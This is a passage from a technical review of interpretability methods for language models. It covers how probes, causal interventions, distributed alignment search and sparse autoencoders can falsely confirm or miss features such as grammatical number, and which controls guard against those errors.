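Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. The list of features that point the same way as the probe was the weak predictor, because such a feature matters little if it is rarely active. A selection that took activation into account did nearly as well as the whole direction, and it moved the probe's reading more than any other set did. The title is therefore somewhat broader than the result, which is that a probe's weights *alone* are a poor guide.

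The overlap of about 12% isn't a reliable measure of the overlap between the features the probe reads and the features the model uses. Ablating the 16 features with the highest gradients changed only 5.4% of the answers, so the gradient list isn't a good list of what the model uses either. Gradients can poorly predict the effect of ablation because they describe very small changes, and ablation is often a large one.

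Tiwari and colleagues also point out that the changes went mostly in one direction. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, which they take as a sign of a causal feature rather than random damage. However, the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so 12.1% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4.4% of the "False" ones. This still supports their interpretation, but much less strongly than the raw counts do. The gap between shared and probe-only features also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. These results all come from one layer of one model, and the probe was for truth, not grammar.

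*COMPASS* (2026) points out that a researcher can compute the difference between two averages for any attention head, including heads that have no effect on the output or the opposite of the intended effect. The same lesson probably applies to features. A researcher can find a direction that separates singular from plural subjects wherever the activations differ, whether or not a later layer uses it.

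### Completeness and intervention selectivity

An intervention can also mislead, because an edit may fail to change its target or may disturb other properties. Harding's requirements for a proper intervention address both problems. Canby, Davies and colleagues proposed a way to measure them in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (first posted in August 2024, published in December 2025).

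Canby and colleagues judge interventions with *validation probes*, which they train separately from any probe that guides the intervention, and on different sentences. One predicts the subject's grammatical number, and another predicts the number of the distractor, the noun just before the verb. The two numbers are correlated in ordinary text, so a probe for one could partly rely on the other. To prevent this, they train the validation probes on sentences selected so that the two numbers are independent.

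*Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes its target. It compares the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention, $\hat P$, with the ideal ones, $P^*$:

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. When the aim is to turn a singular subject into a plural one, the ideal probability of "plural" is 1, so completeness equals the probability that the probe gives to "plural". When the aim is to remove information about number, the ideal is 0.5 for each value. For a property with two values, completeness is then $c = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural" and the factor of 2 makes the score range from 0 to 1.

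*Intervention selectivity* is how little the edit changes other properties. It compares the validation probe's probabilities for the distractor before and after the edit, and divides by the largest change that was possible, $m$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P, P)}{m}$$

If the edit lowers the probe's probability that "senators" is plural from 0.90 to 0.63, the change is 0.27. The largest possible change was 0.90, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.27/0.90 = 0.70. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and arbitrary labels.

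*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2cs/(c+s)$. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so its ordinary average would be 0.5, which is too high. Its harmonic mean is 0.

### Flipping number and removing it

Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, using Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to prefer "locks" to "lock". BERT got 98.6% of them right. They edited the activation at the masked word and compared six methods, each at its most reliable setting. The table shows the results for the last layer:

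| Method | What it does to number | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flips it, using linear probes | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Flips it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Flips it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Flips it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Removes it, using linear probes | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
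| RLACE | Removes it, using a linear projection | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both methods use the same classifiers. INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for number, deletes the direction it relies on, trains another classifier on what is left, and so on. AlterRep takes those classifiers and moves the activation to the opposite side of each one's boundary. Their reliability scores work out as follows:

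$$\frac{2 \times 1.0000 \times 0.7162}{1.0000 + 0.7162} = 0.835 \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.3308 \times 0.7792}{0.3308 + 0.7792} = 0.464$$

INLP disturbed the distractor slightly less than AlterRep did. Its low score comes from its completeness of 0.331, which means the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average. So INLP left the subject's number readable, at least to this probe.

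Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. If a researcher flips the number of "boy" in "the boy with the keys", the edited activation corresponds to the one for "the boys with the keys". Removing number instead leaves an activation that no sentence produces, because an English subject is either singular or plural and the verb has to agree with it. A change in the output may therefore show only that the activation is unusual. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, which could itself lower INLP's score.

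Words like "sheep" are a partial exception. "The sheep near the senators" can continue with "is" or "are", so a model has to handle subjects that could be singular or plural. But an activation that leaves both numbers possible isn't the same as one with no number, and there is no particular reason to expect that deleting some directions from the activation for "author" would produce the first kind.

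Imbalance in the data is another reason to doubt the size of the gap. About 70% of the subjects are singular, and the validation probes trained on sentences with the same proportions. A probe that found no evidence of number would plausibly predict singular with 70% probability, which gives a completeness of only about 0.60. Canby and colleagues hold that the probe should instead give each option 50%, because it is meant to measure what BERT encodes, not to guess the right answer. But ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to do that. INLP's completeness of 0.331 would still be poor against a ceiling of 0.60, but less poor than against a ceiling of 1.

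The more reliable methods also generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep, which flips the feature instead of removing it, eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy at most settings. This is good evidence that the edit changed something BERT uses. It is weaker evidence that flipping is a better method than removal, because a perfect flip should make BERT wrong every time, while a perfect removal should only leave it guessing.

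The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Grammatical number may be stored less linearly in the earlier layers, so a linear edit would miss some of it there. Selectivity covers only one other property, the grammatical number of the distractor, and 83% of the sentences have no distractor. An edit that scrambled tense or word meaning could still get a high score.

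One remedy is to look for side effects in the model's behaviour instead of relying on probes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applies each edit to unrelated questions that the model had answered correctly, and counts how many the model now gets wrong. With the paper's own editing method, Llama 3.1 8B got 21% of them wrong. A similar test of an edit that makes "author" plural could use sentences in which grammatical number doesn't affect the next word.

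### How later work has changed the picture

INLP is a poor representative of removal methods. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared it with two newer methods on BERT. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for the rest. LEACE also deletes a small number of directions, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

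One test of whether BERT uses a property is to remove the property, measure how well BERT still predicts words, and compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting equally many random directions. When one removal method, INLP, deleted 765 directions to remove fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. Deleting 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the drop after INLP can't be attributed to the loss of parts of speech. Another method, mean projection, deleted 45 directions and lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. This difference suggests that BERT uses parts of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct part-of-speech labels back, accuracy rose to 96.8% after mean projection and 92.2% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information.

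These results fit with INLP's low completeness in the earlier study. Canby and colleagues got INLP's best reliability by deleting 8 directions, which left most of the information about number in place. Deleting hundreds removes the property but also much other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't test grammatical number, and a more precise removal still creates a state that no sentence produces. But their work makes it harder to dismiss removal based on INLP's score.

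AlterRep has also scored lower in a later test. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) measured its completeness and selectivity in two models that predict the next word. On agreement sentences from the same Wikipedia collection, its reliability was 0.774 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and only 0.488 in Pythia-70M, where it flipped the subject's number almost perfectly but had a selectivity of 0.323. AlterRep's score evidently depends on the model, so a score from BERT may not hold for other models.

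Khorasani and colleagues' own method, HDMI, moves the activation in whichever direction most increases the model's preference for "are" over "is", without using a probe. In the last layer, that direction is the difference between the two vectors that the model uses to score those words. HDMI reached a reliability of 0.872 in Llama and 0.892 in Pythia, judged only by validation probes. The model's output would have been weak evidence, because an edit designed to raise the preference for "are" will raise it in any model, including one that has no feature for number. So HDMI may be a good way to alter the encoded number, but a changed verb after such an edit is no evidence that the model normally chooses its verbs by number.

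### Letting the output choose the direction

The same worry applies to the most powerful way of finding a direction, *distributed alignment search*, or DAS. DAS starts from a random direction $a$ and leaves the language model itself unchanged. It carries out interchange interventions along $a$ on many sentence pairs and adjusts $a$ so that the source sentence's continuation $y_s$ becomes as probable as possible:

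$$\min_a \; -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log P^*_a(y_s \mid b, s)$$

Unlike a probe, which learns to tell "author" from "authors", distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to swap to change the model's output from "is" to "are". DAS can swap several directions at once, but studies of grammar mostly use one.

In February 2024, Arora and colleagues compared DAS with six other methods in *CausalGym*. They used nine Pythia models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and 29 tasks, including the one about the author and the senators. For every task, layer and position in the sentence, they used each method to find a direction from 400 examples, then measured that direction's average log odds-ratio on 100 new examples. They took the result at the best position in each layer and averaged these results over the layers.

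They worried that DAS was powerful enough to produce an effect whether or not the model had a relevant mechanism. So they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. The sentences stayed the same, but the singular and plural continuations became arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". No model has a rule that one author calls for "dog" and several authors for "give". If a method can still make the swap work, that part of its success has nothing to do with grammar. Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on the arbitrary task from the effect on the real one. The results for the model with 1 billion parameters were:

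| Method | Raw effect | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Two clusters, found without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A raw effect of 10.74 means the balance between the two continuations shifted by a factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. After the subtraction, the probe scores higher than DAS except in the three smallest models, where DAS leads, though only by 2.87 to 2.86 at 70 million parameters. The gap is wider in the largest model than at 1 billion parameters, with 3.79 for the probe and 2.48 for DAS.

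These scores don't establish that probes find better directions than DAS, because the control affects the two methods differently. Renaming the continuations doesn't change which sentences belong together, so a probe learns the same direction for both tasks. Its control score therefore measures only whether moving along that direction also affects "dog" and "give". Sometimes it pushed them the wrong way, which is why subtracting the control effect could raise the probe's score from 3.66 to 4.24. DAS, however, learns a new direction that maximizes its effect on the arbitrary task. Subtracting that effect assumes that DAS produces just as much artificial effect when a real mechanism is available, which may not be true. The drop from 10.74 to 3.34 is a reason to distrust the higher score, but 3.34 may not be the true size of the effect.

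Arora and colleagues found that DAS produced effects even in an untrained model, confirming an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues. A large effect after a DAS intervention can therefore come from a route to the output that the method created and the model doesn't normally use.

Later studies have kept DAS and improved the controls. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) train every intervention five times from different starting points. They also train a control on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped, and report the difference in effect between the intervention and the control. Boguraev and colleagues also test the learned direction on material it was not trained for. A direction trained on "The man/men beside the car" and "is/are" should work with other verbs, and perhaps in other languages, but it should not be able to switch the model's output between "dog"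 and "run" or control an unrelated construction.

This is a better test than asking what DAS could have learned from arbitrary labels, because it examines the direction the researcher wants to make a claim about. In all four models, directions for subject-verb agreement had significantly larger effects in other languages than on these controls. If DAS had built a direction just to change "is" to "are", there would be no obvious reason to expect it to change the Italian "è" to "sono".

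### Watching a mechanism develop

*CausalGym* also used interventions to follow two abilities through the training of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. One was choosing "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but "some" after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In the fully trained model, the information that the sentence is negative moves from "No" to the end in steps. Swapping it changes the model's choice at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones.

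The model acquired this mechanism gradually. After 1,000 training steps, swaps at the opening word and the main verb had an effect. The auxiliary "has" became important in the middle layers by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. The model took longer to learn the second ability, leaving a gap at the end of a sentence like "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". By step 2,000 the mechanism involved "who", the following "the" and the final word, but it involved the main verb only after step 10,000. In both cases the model first moved the information directly to where it was needed and added the intermediate positions later.

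Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn these mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. The order of the stages is fairly convincing, since probes and DAS largely agreed on which positions mattered in each layer. It is harder to tell whether the changes were sudden, because a gradual change that took a few hundred steps would look like a jump between checkpoints a thousand steps apart. DAS also finds some effect before any training, so only an increase over that starting level is evidence that the model has learned something.

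## When a test passes without the feature, or fails with it

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can produce the predicted change even in an untrained model, so a model can pass a test for a feature it doesn't have. It can also fail a test for a feature it does have. A test for a feature therefore has two error rates, much like a medical test:

$$\alpha = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{feature absent}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{feature present})$$

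A pass multiplies the odds that the feature exists by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and a failure multiplies them by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose a test passes for 90% of real features ($\beta = 0.1$) but also passes 60% of the time when the feature is absent ($\alpha = 0.6$). A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which does very little to confirm the claim. A failure cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were, which is fairly good evidence against it.

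Researchers can estimate $\alpha$ by running the test where the feature cannot exist, and $\beta$ by running it where someone has deliberately put the feature there.

### Untrained networks and partly random autoencoders

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples activated that feature.

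In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The gap was wider in the small models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

This control suggests that the descriptions were mostly about which word was present. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a unit for "senators", and the label "the word *senators*" will be correct. The score therefore doesn't show that the network had learned something. Heap and colleagues separated trained from random networks better by measuring how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. But the spread was also high in the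 control with random word vectors, so it is useful only alongside a good description.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version kept the SAE's directions at their random starting values throughout training. Another let them move but kept their cosine similarity to those values at 0.8 or more. A third froze the weights that determine when each unit becomes active. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out concepts with a few units (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

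The version with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, activations have 2,304 dimensions and a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The SAE may therefore have learned something even in this version, but its good scores show that the scores barely respond to a severe restriction on what it can learn. That makes them poor evidence that a particular unit matches one of the model's own features.

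### Alignment maps that fit any network

Interventions have the same problem if the method for finding the feature is too flexible. DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps one of them and rotates back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can also bend and stretch the space. A function that converts activations to the new coordinates, whether a rotation or a network, is called an alignment map.

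The main language task was to complete texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model has a variable for the order of the names, and that swapping it should switch the answer. With the flexible maps, the swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time on new examples, even in Pythia models with random weights. The swaps also worked in two small trained models that had never learned the task.

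An untrained network can pass the test because it still gives different texts different activations. A flexible enough map can identify the text from its activation, compute the answer itself, and output an altered activation that makes the network produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. The test therefore has a false-pass rate of essentially 100% if the map is unrestricted.

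Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, they could miss a feature that the model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. This is compatible with the strong evidence Sutter and colleagues cite that some information is encoded non-linearly, because a model can encode information without using it. For grammatical number, a linear map still seems the sensible default.

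### Constructions that nobody believes in

An untrained network is easy to reject because it differs from a trained one in many ways. A harder check is to keep the trained model and test a hypothesis known to be false. Dunn and Eida (2025) did this with grammatical constructions in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five types, such as passives, and looked for distinctions *within* each type that no linguist would recognise.

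In one experiment, the researchers invented names like "the Reverted Focus construction". They gave GPT-4 an example sentence and asked it to pick the three instances of the construction from six sentences, all of the same type. GPT-4 sorted pairs of sentences consistently 90% to 95% of the time, whichever name and example it received. In the other experiment, the researchers split the sentences of each type into two clusters by their average activations in Pythia-1.4B, then trained classifiers to tell the clusters apart. These classifiers scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, while classifiers for the real sentence types scored 0.79 to 0.93.

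Neither result is good evidence that the models learned extra constructions. The classifier was almost certain to succeed because the clusters came from the same activations it used, and this kind of clustering leaves a flat boundary between two groups, which a linear classifier can find. The sorting result lacks a baseline from random sorting. If each prompt drew its six sentences afresh from the 100, most pairs of sentences that appeared together under a given name did so only once, and a pair that appears together only once can't be sorted inconsistently.

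The warning about method still applies, because a linguist who had proposed one of these constructions in good faith and tested it this way would have reported a success. In a fairer decoy test, researchers would define the false categories before looking at the activations, so that the test has a real chance of rejecting them.

### The dispute over swapping along a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how swapping the value along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

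$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third entry carries the number to the output. The first entry varies with the input, but its weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, and swap along $a = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The base activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the source activation is $(5, 0, 5)$, so their values along $a$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. Adding the difference along $a$ gives

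$$(1,0,1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2}\,a = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is $2\times 2 + 1\times 1 = 5$, as if $a$ had carried the number. Swapping either entry alone would have left the output at 1. The combined direction works because the first entry differs between the inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second entry, where it affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 with texts like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the model has to name the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Swapping activations along it cut the log odds in favour of the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream,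 the running total that every layer adds to, kept nearly all of its effect under the same check (127.5%, down from 140.7%).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the small network, $(0,0,1)$ is the direction that carries the number. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

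That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the output is then 5 after all. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller.) The output is also 5 for the misleading direction, because the remainder always points the same way in a network with a single output. So the check still cannot tell the two directions apart here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions swap roles.

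Wu and colleagues argue more generally that nothing prevents a real input from producing activations with components along directions that later weights ignore. A genuine feature may lie partly along such directions, in which case some loss under the check is normal.

They also think Makelov and colleagues found nothing in the MLP layer to begin with, since the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They add that a percentage reduction in log odds can look large when the probability has barely changed, such as from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% takes such odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

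When Makelov and colleagues swapped the layer's *entire* activation, the log odds moved 8% the wrong way, which is the best evidence that the MLP direction was misleading. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, swapping everything should have worked at least roughly as well as swapping one direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two signals that usually cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in layer after layer. Wu and colleagues prefer to call the effect a fact about the network's geometry rather than an illusion, but under either description it doesn't support the claim that the model normally uses the direction.

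### Making gender control the verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) extended the dispute to subject-verb agreement. It tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The verb would be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter".

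They still found a "feature" for the rule in Pythia-1B. Their alignment map was barely more flexible than ordinary DAS, since it was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. Swapping one coordinate between sentences made the verb change with the subject's gender. The map had combined a direction that separates men from women with one that shifts the balance between "is" and "are". This problem is more general than the one Makelov and colleagues described, because neither direction has to be inactive in normal use. Plain rotations had a weaker effect, but *Parasite Features* proves that they can also find false features under stricter conditions.

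The researchers could recognise the false feature by its geometry. They moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded which verb form was more likely at each point. For the gender rule, the direction that separated the two groups of sentences was at right angles to the direction that changed the verb, and both groups lay where the intervention had no effect. For the real rule, number agreement, singular sentences lay in the region where singular verbs were more likely before any intervention, and plural sentences lay in the region where plural verbs were. An intervention on a genuine feature should move a singular sentence's activation to where the activations of plural sentences normally are.

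A second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the feature, which records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The map found it in Llama-3.1-8B, and swapping it changed the sums as predicted. But removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random dimensions. The drop is slightly larger than random removals usually caused, but tiny for a step that so many sums depend on. Sutter and colleagues rightly add that a model can compensate for removed parts, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the feature.

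### Planted features

False failures are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. One solution is to plant known features in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of units, and counted how many of the planted directions the units matched.

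When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, the best type of SAE recovered 43% of them and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. Yet all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. A test that starts by searching SAE units would have missed 57% to 93% of these features. A detector of ungrammatical sentences would be at particular risk of being missed if such sentences are rare in the SAE's training text.

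The exact rates may not carry over to real models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 80 to 320 active units in 2,304 dimensions used by the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The rates also depended heavily on the type of SAE. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them and another matched 3 of the 3,200.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) planted the features in the training text. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages with exact rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. Over 99% of the strings the models produced followed the rules. In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, so a model that follows the rules this reliably has to treat adjectives differently from other words.

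The SAEs contained a feature that was active only on adjectives. But when Menon and colleagues held it at values from strongly negative to strongly positive, neither the mix of words nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. A feature for counting unfinished arithmetic expressions had no effect either.

They then added a term to the SAE's training that rewarded causal effects. It takes the SAE's unit values $l_1$ and $l_2$ for two similar tokens, blends them in some proportion $\lambda$, and penalises the difference between the model's output for the blend and the same blend of its two outputs:

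$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = d\big(g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2),\; \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big)$$

Here $g$ turns the SAE's values into the model's output, and $d$ is the average squared difference. After this training, changing the adjective feature shifted the following words as expected. Nothing in the training specifies adjectives or nouns, so it is less open than DAS to the objection that it created the effect the researchers wanted to see.

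The original result was a correct failure for the claim that the model used *that SAE feature*, but would be a false failure for the claim that the model had any usable representation of adjectives. The method with the added term found causal features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, whose possible next words depend on their place in the sentence. Menon and colleagues suggest that the term favours features with a simple, nearly linear path to the output.

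### Why tests miss real features

*Feature absorption* is a fault of SAEs that can make a general feature look unreliable. Suppose a model has a direction $p$ for plural nouns and a perpendicular direction $s$ for the word "senators", both of length one, and that its activation at "senators" is $p + s$. An SAE could reconstruct this with a "plural" unit and a "senators" unit, each with a weight of 1. But since "senators" is always plural, it could instead use one unit that points along $p + s$, with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Training for sparsity favors the single unit because it reconstructs the activation equally well with a total weight of 1.41 instead of 2.

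The "plural" unit then stays inactive at "senators" while still responding to rarer plurals. A researcher who switches it off will find that "senators" still takes a plural verb, and may wrongly conclude that the model has no general feature for number, when in fact the SAE has split that feature across several units. A probe can reveal the split, because the direction of the "senators" unit will have a large component along the probe's direction for plurals.

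Backup pathways can hide the effect of an ablation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that normally inactive components can take over when a researcher removes another. One check is to repeat the ablation while holding the suspected backups at the values they had in the unaltered run. If agreement fails only when the backups can't respond, they were compensating. Holding *every* later component fixed would be a mistake, since the feature may normally affect the verb through some of them.

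A feature can also be spread across many parts of a model, so that no single part passes the test. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's attention heads. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer in about 70% of cases, but each of that layer's heads scored 0% alone. The two most important heads together scored under 20%, and the score approached its maximum only when nearly all the heads were included. Testing the heads one by one would have missed the feature.

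The choice of measure can contribute to both errors. Wu and colleagues count only changed answers, so a head that shifts the odds without changing the answer scores zero, which makes false failures more likely. Makelov and colleagues measure log odds, which would capture that partial effect but would also pick up small effects from directions the model doesn't use, making false passes more likely. It is therefore worth reporting both measures.

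Finally, an intervention may create an *unnatural activation*. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with a simple geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. They found that three common methods produce unnatural activations in practice: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS.

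A departure from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, but otherwise it can make a test pass without the feature or fail with it. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the difference between two average activations switches the output to the intended class. In one case this works only by activating a unit that no natural input activates, so the test passes falsely. An unnatural activation can also disrupt the output so badly that the predicted change never appears, or appears along with nonsense. In Menon and colleagues' English model, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the improved adjective feature noticeably changed the mix of words. A test that required grammatical output might have rejected a feature that was working as predicted.

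Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing altered activations that were far from natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. They warn that staying close to natural activations lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it. They recommend reporting the distance between altered and natural activations and trying the same intervention in varied contexts.

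### Controls to include

No single control catches all of these errors. For a claim that some direction or SAE feature represents grammatical number, a researcher could choose from the following:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole search and test on a copy of the model with random weights | A false pass that comes from the text or the method rather than from learning |
| Repeat it with an SAE whose directions stay random | A false pass from a score that hardly depends on what the SAE learned |
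| Test a false rule chosen in advance, such as gender controlling the verb | A false pass from a method that can confirm almost any hypothesis |
| Swap the component's whole activation as well as the one direction | A false pass through a normally inactive pathway |
| Check that edited singular sentences land where plural ones normally are | Either error, if the activation is unnatural |
| Run the test on planted features, or on one that other evidence already supports in the same model | A false failure from a test that is too insensitive |
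| Compare SAE units with a probe's direction for number | A false failure from feature absorption |
| Test heads and layers in groups as well as singly | A false failure because the feature is spread out |
| Hold suspected backups at their original values during ablation | A false failure because other components compensate |

Controls for false passes should repeat every step of the original test, including the search for the best layer and the best feature. When researchers pick the best of thousands of candidate directions, it may pass by chance, so comparing it with one random direction is too lenient.

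One decoy is also too few to estimate how often false rules pass the test. If a researcher tries 20 independent false rules and none passes, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the researcher tries only one and it doesn't pass, the rate could be as high as 95%.

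## Why passing several criteria together is stronger evidence

A unit can meet almost any single criterion without having the claimed function. Suppose a researcher claims that an SAE feature detects ungrammatical sentences, and finds that removing it makes such sentences more probable. Removing a real detector would have this effect, but so would removing a unit that tracks how awkward the text is in general. The effect might also come from general damage to the model, because an edit that spreads predictions more evenly across words raises the probability of unlikely words, including wrong verbs. Further criteria are worth adding if they distinguish the claim from alternatives like these.

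### Matching criteria to rivals

The table compares a real detector with four rivals on three criteria:

| What is really going on | Removing the unit makes ungrammatical sentences more probable | Removing it leaves grammatical sentences alone | It stays inactive on correct sentences with the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit detects errors | passes | passes | passes |
| The model doesn't use the unit | fails | passes | can pass |
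| The unit tracks general fluency | passes | fails | can pass |
| The unit responds to a particular word | can pass | can pass | fails |
| The edit damages the model | can pass | fails | can pass |

The easiest rival explanation to overlook is that a unit detects a particular word rather than the claimed feature. In BLiMP's pair "The truck has clearly/\*ever tipped over", a unit that detects "ever" is active only in the ungrammatical sentence, so removing it can't affect the grammatical one. To expose such a unit, a researcher has to try a grammatical sentence that contains "ever", such as "No truck has ever tipped over".

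Each criterion in the table rules out a rival explanation that the other two may not. A fourth criterion would add nothing if every rival explanation could meet it, however demanding it sounded. Hardy and Padó follow the same principle in their three-part test.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality and ability, and Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed judging such tests by several criteria jointly. *Convergent* validation requires different methods of measuring the same trait to agree, while *discriminant* validation requires that a test not correlate too closely with tests of other traits. Two questionnaires may agree only because people answer all questionnaires in a similar way, so the matrix shows the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

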